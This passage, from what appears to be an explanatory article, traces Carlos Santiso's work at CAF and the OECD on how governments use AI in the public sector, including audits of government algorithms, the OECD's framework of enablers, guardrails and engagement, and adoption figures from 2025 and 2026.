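| Costa Rica, Mexico | Solid commitment; Costa Rica needs support in some areas, and Mexico's priorities are unclear |
| Barbados, Panama; slightly behind them, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Jamaica and Paraguay | Some initial capacity, such as data protection laws |
| Bolivia, Trinidad and Tobago, Venezuela | Significant effort needed, and possibly help from neighbours |

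Mexico had published the region's first national AI strategy and had once been a leader, so an early plan did not guarantee later progress. The missing budgets and timetables also fit Santiso's warning about plans that exceed a government's capacity.

The assessments are more reliable on plans and institutions than on results. Much of the information came from the agencies in charge of digital government, which had an interest in looking competent. Governments reviewed the drafts, so they could correct errors but also press for a more favourable description. A country can also have an ethical framework, a data strategy and a coordinating body while its AI systems work badly.

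In 13 recommendations, OECD/CAF advised governments to adopt national strategies for AI in the public sector, base them on a data strategy, and sustain both after the initial announcement. It also advised them to put the OECD's AI principles into practice, give somebody lasting responsibility for leading the work, and support cities and regions as well as ministries.

The most ambitious recommendation was to explore a joint regional strategy in which countries would lead where they were strongest. Colombia could guide the work on ethics, Uruguay on data and Argentina on experimentation. Weaker administrations would not have to work everything out for themselves, but they would still need staff to adapt the advice and run the systems. Cooperation might also be hard to arrange. MIT Technology Review had found in *The Global AI Agenda* (2020), which OECD/CAF cite, that political instability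 and limited international collaboration were holding back AI efforts in the region.

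## The OECD from 2022: advising governments on their own use of AI

Santiso moved from CAF to the OECD in the first half of 2022. The report on Latin America that the two organisations published in March lists him as a CAF director. On 22 June he was on a panel in Brussels as an OECD head of division, according to the European Commission's account of the event (Farrell, Giubilei and colleagues, 2023).

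His new division was Innovative, Digital and Open Government, or INDIGO, in the OECD's Public Governance Directorate. It includes a digital government unit, and its staff also work on civic participation and the design of public services. Santiso now advised governments but no longer had loans to offer them. Of the countries in the OECD's 2023 index of digital government, 70 percent had used AI to improve their internal processes, but only 33 percent had used it to design or carry out policy.

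### The Brussels essay

After the conference, Santiso used *Artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2022) to look back on the work he had led at CAF and set out what he thought governments should do next. He argued that the debate on AI focused on governments as regulators and funders and paid too little attention to them as users. Governments could use AI to automate routine work, make better decisions based on predictions, and fit services to the people who need them. The main danger he named was data that leaves out part of society, which leads to biased decisions and exclusion. He also warned that governments would lose public trust when problems with their algorithms came to light.

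His first condition was a strategy that governments could act on. More than 60 countries had a national AI strategy by then, but some were little more than lists of principles or projects. He cited Colombia's as a model because it named objectives, responsible bodies, deadlines, funding and ways to monitor progress.

Santiso also wanted auditors to help check the government's own algorithms, along with ombudspersons, rule-making bodies and the agencies that run the systems. He had spent the 2000s studying how auditors check governments' accounts. Canada already required agencies that planned to automate decisions to fill in a questionnaire. The answers produced a risk score, which determined what the agency had to do next. In the Netherlands, the national audit office examined nine government algorithms and found that six failed basic requirements. Nine is too few to show how common such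 failures are, but the result shows that an auditor can find serious problems in systems already in use.

He wanted these bodies to work together much more closely than before. Farrell and colleagues summarise the panel without saying who made which point, but in one passage close to the essay, they report that public bodies will be less afraid to experiment if future auditors help develop the standards for algorithms. That may well be true, but an auditor who helped write a standard may be slow to conclude that it is bad. Santiso had described this "paradox of independence" in 2006, but the essay, which the OECD published on its public innovation website, doesn't return to it.

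The rest of the essay covers what he called the "three Ps": people, partnerships and procurement. Public servants need to understand what AI can do, although few need to become experts. Governments should work with universities, civil society and start-ups, and learn to buy technology less rigidly. In the United States, where the procurement rules run to more than 2,000 pages, a handbook pointed out the flexibility that agencies already had. Santiso thought the main limit was a lack of expertise inside government, as he had with govtech at CAF.

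A year later he discussed the subject in *Unleashing the power of AI* (2023), an episode of Oxford Policy Pod, a podcast by students at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The topics included access to AI-based services and how to regulate AI, which the essay had mostly left out. The host, Paola Galvez Callirgos, later worked as a consultant on the justice section of the OECD's 2025 report. In February 2024 he was on a panel about AI in government services with executives from Microsoft and the AI company Presight, according to the World Governments Summit's *Dr. Carlos Santiso*.

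### The 2024 paper

*Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (Ubaldi and Zapata, 2024) first outlined the framework that the OECD now uses. Barbara-Chiara Ubaldi, Santiso's deputy, and Ricardo Zapata, a policy analyst, wrote it under Santiso's supervision, and two directors above him advised on its approach and scope. Government delegates commented on a draft in late 2023, and the OECD's Public Governance Committee approved the final version on 11 June 2024. Because so many people shaped the paper, it is poor evidence of what any one of them thinks.

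Ubaldi and Zapata drew their examples from a pool of 71 uses of AI in 31 countries, which the OECD had collected in 2023. They sorted them by the part of government that used the system and by what it was supposed to improve:

| Part of government | Intended gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal operations | Efficiency | Sweden's companies registry sorts its incoming email |
| Policymaking | Effectiveness | Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, counts people in the city centre to inform its road safety and business policies |
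| Service delivery | Responsiveness | A Norwegian chatbot, Frida, answered questions about benefits during the pandemic |
| Oversight | Accountability | Canada's transport ministry tested software that picks out risky air cargo before loading |

The last row fits only loosely, because software that screens cargo checks on shippers and doesn't make the ministry more answerable. The same is true of most systems that look for benefit fraud. Ubaldi and Zapata count fraud detection among the ways AI can strengthen accountability, but they list fraud prevention, alongside policing, immigration and welfare, among the sensitive areas where governments must take special care. Both points are reasonable, so a government can't tell how risky a system is from its purpose alone.

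Accountability is also the main difference from Santiso's essay. In 2022 he treated it as something governments owe people when they use AI, whereas Ubaldi and Zapata also treat it as something AI can improve. He probably hadn't changed his mind, since at CAF he had already written about software that helps auditors find suspicious contracts. He also kept the essay's idea that governments must meet a higher standard than companies. The OECD's 2025 report cites a 2023 work of his on governments' duty of care to the public.

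In August 2024 OECD.AI, the organisation's policy observatory, published a short post by Santiso with the same title as the paper. According to its summary, the post outlines AI's benefits, risks and policy issues for governments, so it probably introduced the paper rather than making a new argument.

### Two hundred uses of AI

The OECD published a much larger report, *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, on 18 September 2025. INDIGO coordinated it under Santiso's direction, though the OECD doesn't credit him with drafting any of it. Marco Daglio, acting head of the digital government unit, supervised the work, and Jamie Berryhill, Ubaldi and Zapata managed the project. Berryhill and Zapata, who had also drafted the report with CAF, wrote the first three chapters. A larger group, mostly from INDIGO, wrote the chapter on what governments should do, and specialists from across the OECD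 covered individual functions of government, such as tax and justice.

The researchers collected 200 uses of AI in 11 functions of government through desk research, meetings with officials, and the OECD's existing collections of government innovations and AI policies. Public services, justice and civic participation had the most cases, while policy evaluation, tax administration and civil service reform had relatively few. Most systems used fixed rules or established kinds of machine learning. Generative AI was less common.

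The OECD also sorted the cases by purpose:

- 57 percent were meant to automate, streamline or tailor processes and services.
- 45 percent supported decisions or forecasts.
- 30 percent were for accountability or for spotting anomalies.
- 4 percent let people outside government use a government system for their own ends, such as a Greek AI library of 50,000 publications.

The shares add up to more than 100 because a case can have several purposes.

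The OECD chapter *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI across functions* states that these findings describe the collection and don't generalise to all government AI. For instance, a tax agency may use a lot of AI but say little about it, so that tax evaders don't learn how it selects cases. Officials also have more reason to tell the OECD about a promising project than about one they abandoned. The collection is useful for seeing what governments have tried, but it can't show which function uses AI most or how often projects fail.

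The summary also overstates the evidence of results. It mentions "tangible impacts" but then cites a forecast by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, that AI could automate 84 percent of repetitive public service transactions in the United Kingdom and save 1,200 person-years of work annually. Elsewhere in the report, the OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* states more cautiously that AI has not yet transformed government.

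The report describes AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, as very early systems with many limitations. Agents are already far more capable than that, and the OECD's cases offer little guidance on software that acts for an official instead of sorting, predicting or answering questions.

### Enablers, guardrails and engagement

The OECD's advice has three parts. One is the enablers, which a government needs before it can use AI well: governance, data, digital infrastructure, skills, investment, procurement and partnerships. Santiso's three Ps are all on this list. Most governments need to do more to plan their investment in AI, as only 15 percent had a framework for it in 2023.

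Some guardrails, or safeguards, are binding. For example, a United States policy from April 2025 requires federal agencies to follow minimum risk management practices for AI that could have significant effects. Other guardrails are guidance, such as Ireland's guidelines for public servants. Guidance can make officials bolder as well as more careful, because teams no longer have to work out for themselves what the law allows.

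Engagement means involving the people who will use a system or live with its decisions, including civil servants. In eolas Magazine, Zapata gave the example of a citizens' assembly in Belgium in 2024, where 60 randomly selected people discussed the future of AI in the European Union. An assembly like that can advise on general principles, but it's less suited to finding out why people can't use a particular benefits website. To learn that, an agency would need to watch some of them try.

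*Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, the chapter that sets out the OECD's framework, recommends measures in proportion to the risk and a gradual plan that suits each country's capacity. It also counts inaction as a risk, because a government that waits until every uncertainty is resolved may never build the skills to catch up. The point about skills is fair, but it's a weaker reason to deploy any particular system, since a government can train its staff and run small trials without putting an unproven tool into service.

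The same chapter advises governments to start from the problem and ask whether AI is the best way to solve it. It cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that found surprisingly little evidence on how well AI tools work. It also cites RAND research that traced many failed projects to a poor understanding of the problem or to needless use of AI. Like *Wait No More*, it warns that adding AI to an existing procedure may simply automate inefficiency.

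### Starting with low-risk uses

The OECD's most practical advice is to begin with uses that offer high benefits at low risk, especially where a government has little experience. But most governments can't tell which uses those are because, as the OECD admits, they lack the means to measure spending efficiency, service quality and potential harm across their AI projects, either in advance or afterwards.

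Sweden's companies registry uses software to forward incoming emails to the right employee. The software scans each email for certain key phrases and, if it finds one, forwards the email accordingly. Otherwise, it assesses the whole text and chooses a recipient based on what employees did with earlier emails. According to Ubaldi and Zapata, it sorts about 60 percent of incoming email.

The risk is easy to judge without data. When the software sends a message to the wrong person, that person passes it on, so the mistake usually causes a delay. Frida, the Norwegian chatbot, is riskier because someone who gets a wrong answer about a benefit may not apply for it. A system that decides who receives the benefit is riskier than Frida.

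The benefit is harder to judge. Suppose the registry gets 1,000 messages a week and a person needs 30 seconds to sort each one. The software sorts 60 percent of them, which saves five hours. If it sends 5 percent of those to the wrong person and each mistake takes ten minutes to fix, correcting the 30 mistakes takes up the five hours saved. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 60 percent.) Employees also misdirect messages, so the registry would need to compare their error rate with the software's. It can't work out either rate from the share of email the software sorts. Frida's headline figure, 80 percent of enquiries resolved without a civil servant, has a similar weakness. It is impressive if the agency could distinguish people who got their answer from people who gave up.

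A case like Sweden's requires fairly little under the framework. The registry needs good records of where earlier messages went, somebody to check a sample of the software's choices, and a way for staff to report mistakes. It should also ask why people are writing. If hundreds of them have the same question about a form, rewriting the form would help more than sorting their emails faster.

Governments can therefore act now on the advice about risk, which they can usually estimate by asking who a mistake would harm and how easily somebody could reverse it. To find the high-benefit uses, they need to have measured how well an office worked before it adopted the software, and few will have done so.

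### What governments had in place by 2026

The OECD kept the framework in its 2026 Digital Government Outlook, which offers a partial test of whether governments follow the advice. All member countries have at least one kind of guardrail. Far fewer have the specific measures that would catch a bad system, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, the Outlook's chapter on AI:

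| Measure | Countries, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Central support for buying AI | 21 |
| Compulsory risk assessment before deployment | 14 |
| Training in the use of AI for public services | 13 |
| Training in the use of AI for policymaking | 13 |
| Internal review committees | 12 |
| Audits after deployment | 11 |
| Formal transparency standard | 11 |

The OECD's view that safeguards should match the risk could justify some of these gaps, since a tool that sorts email doesn't need a committee to oversee it. It can't justify skipping the risk assessment, because an agency has to make some assessment, however brief, to know that a system is low-risk. Only 14 countries, or 39 percent, require one. That figure covers only formal rules, since agencies elsewhere may assess risk voluntarily and agencies in those 14 may treat the assessment as a formality.

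The Outlook also suggests that funding for AI has outpaced expertise. Most member countries fund AI projects, but 15 of the 36 offer no central help with buying AI, so agencies must negotiate over data rights and dependence on a supplier on their own. Santiso had named people and procurement as priorities in 2022, and both were still weak four years later.

The 2025 report, the latest dated document that gives Santiso's post, lists him as head of INDIGO. An undated profile on The Org, a website that publishes organisation charts, lists him in the same job in Paris. The profile also credits him with more than 112 loans worth over US$5.5 billion from his years in development banking, but doesn't list them.
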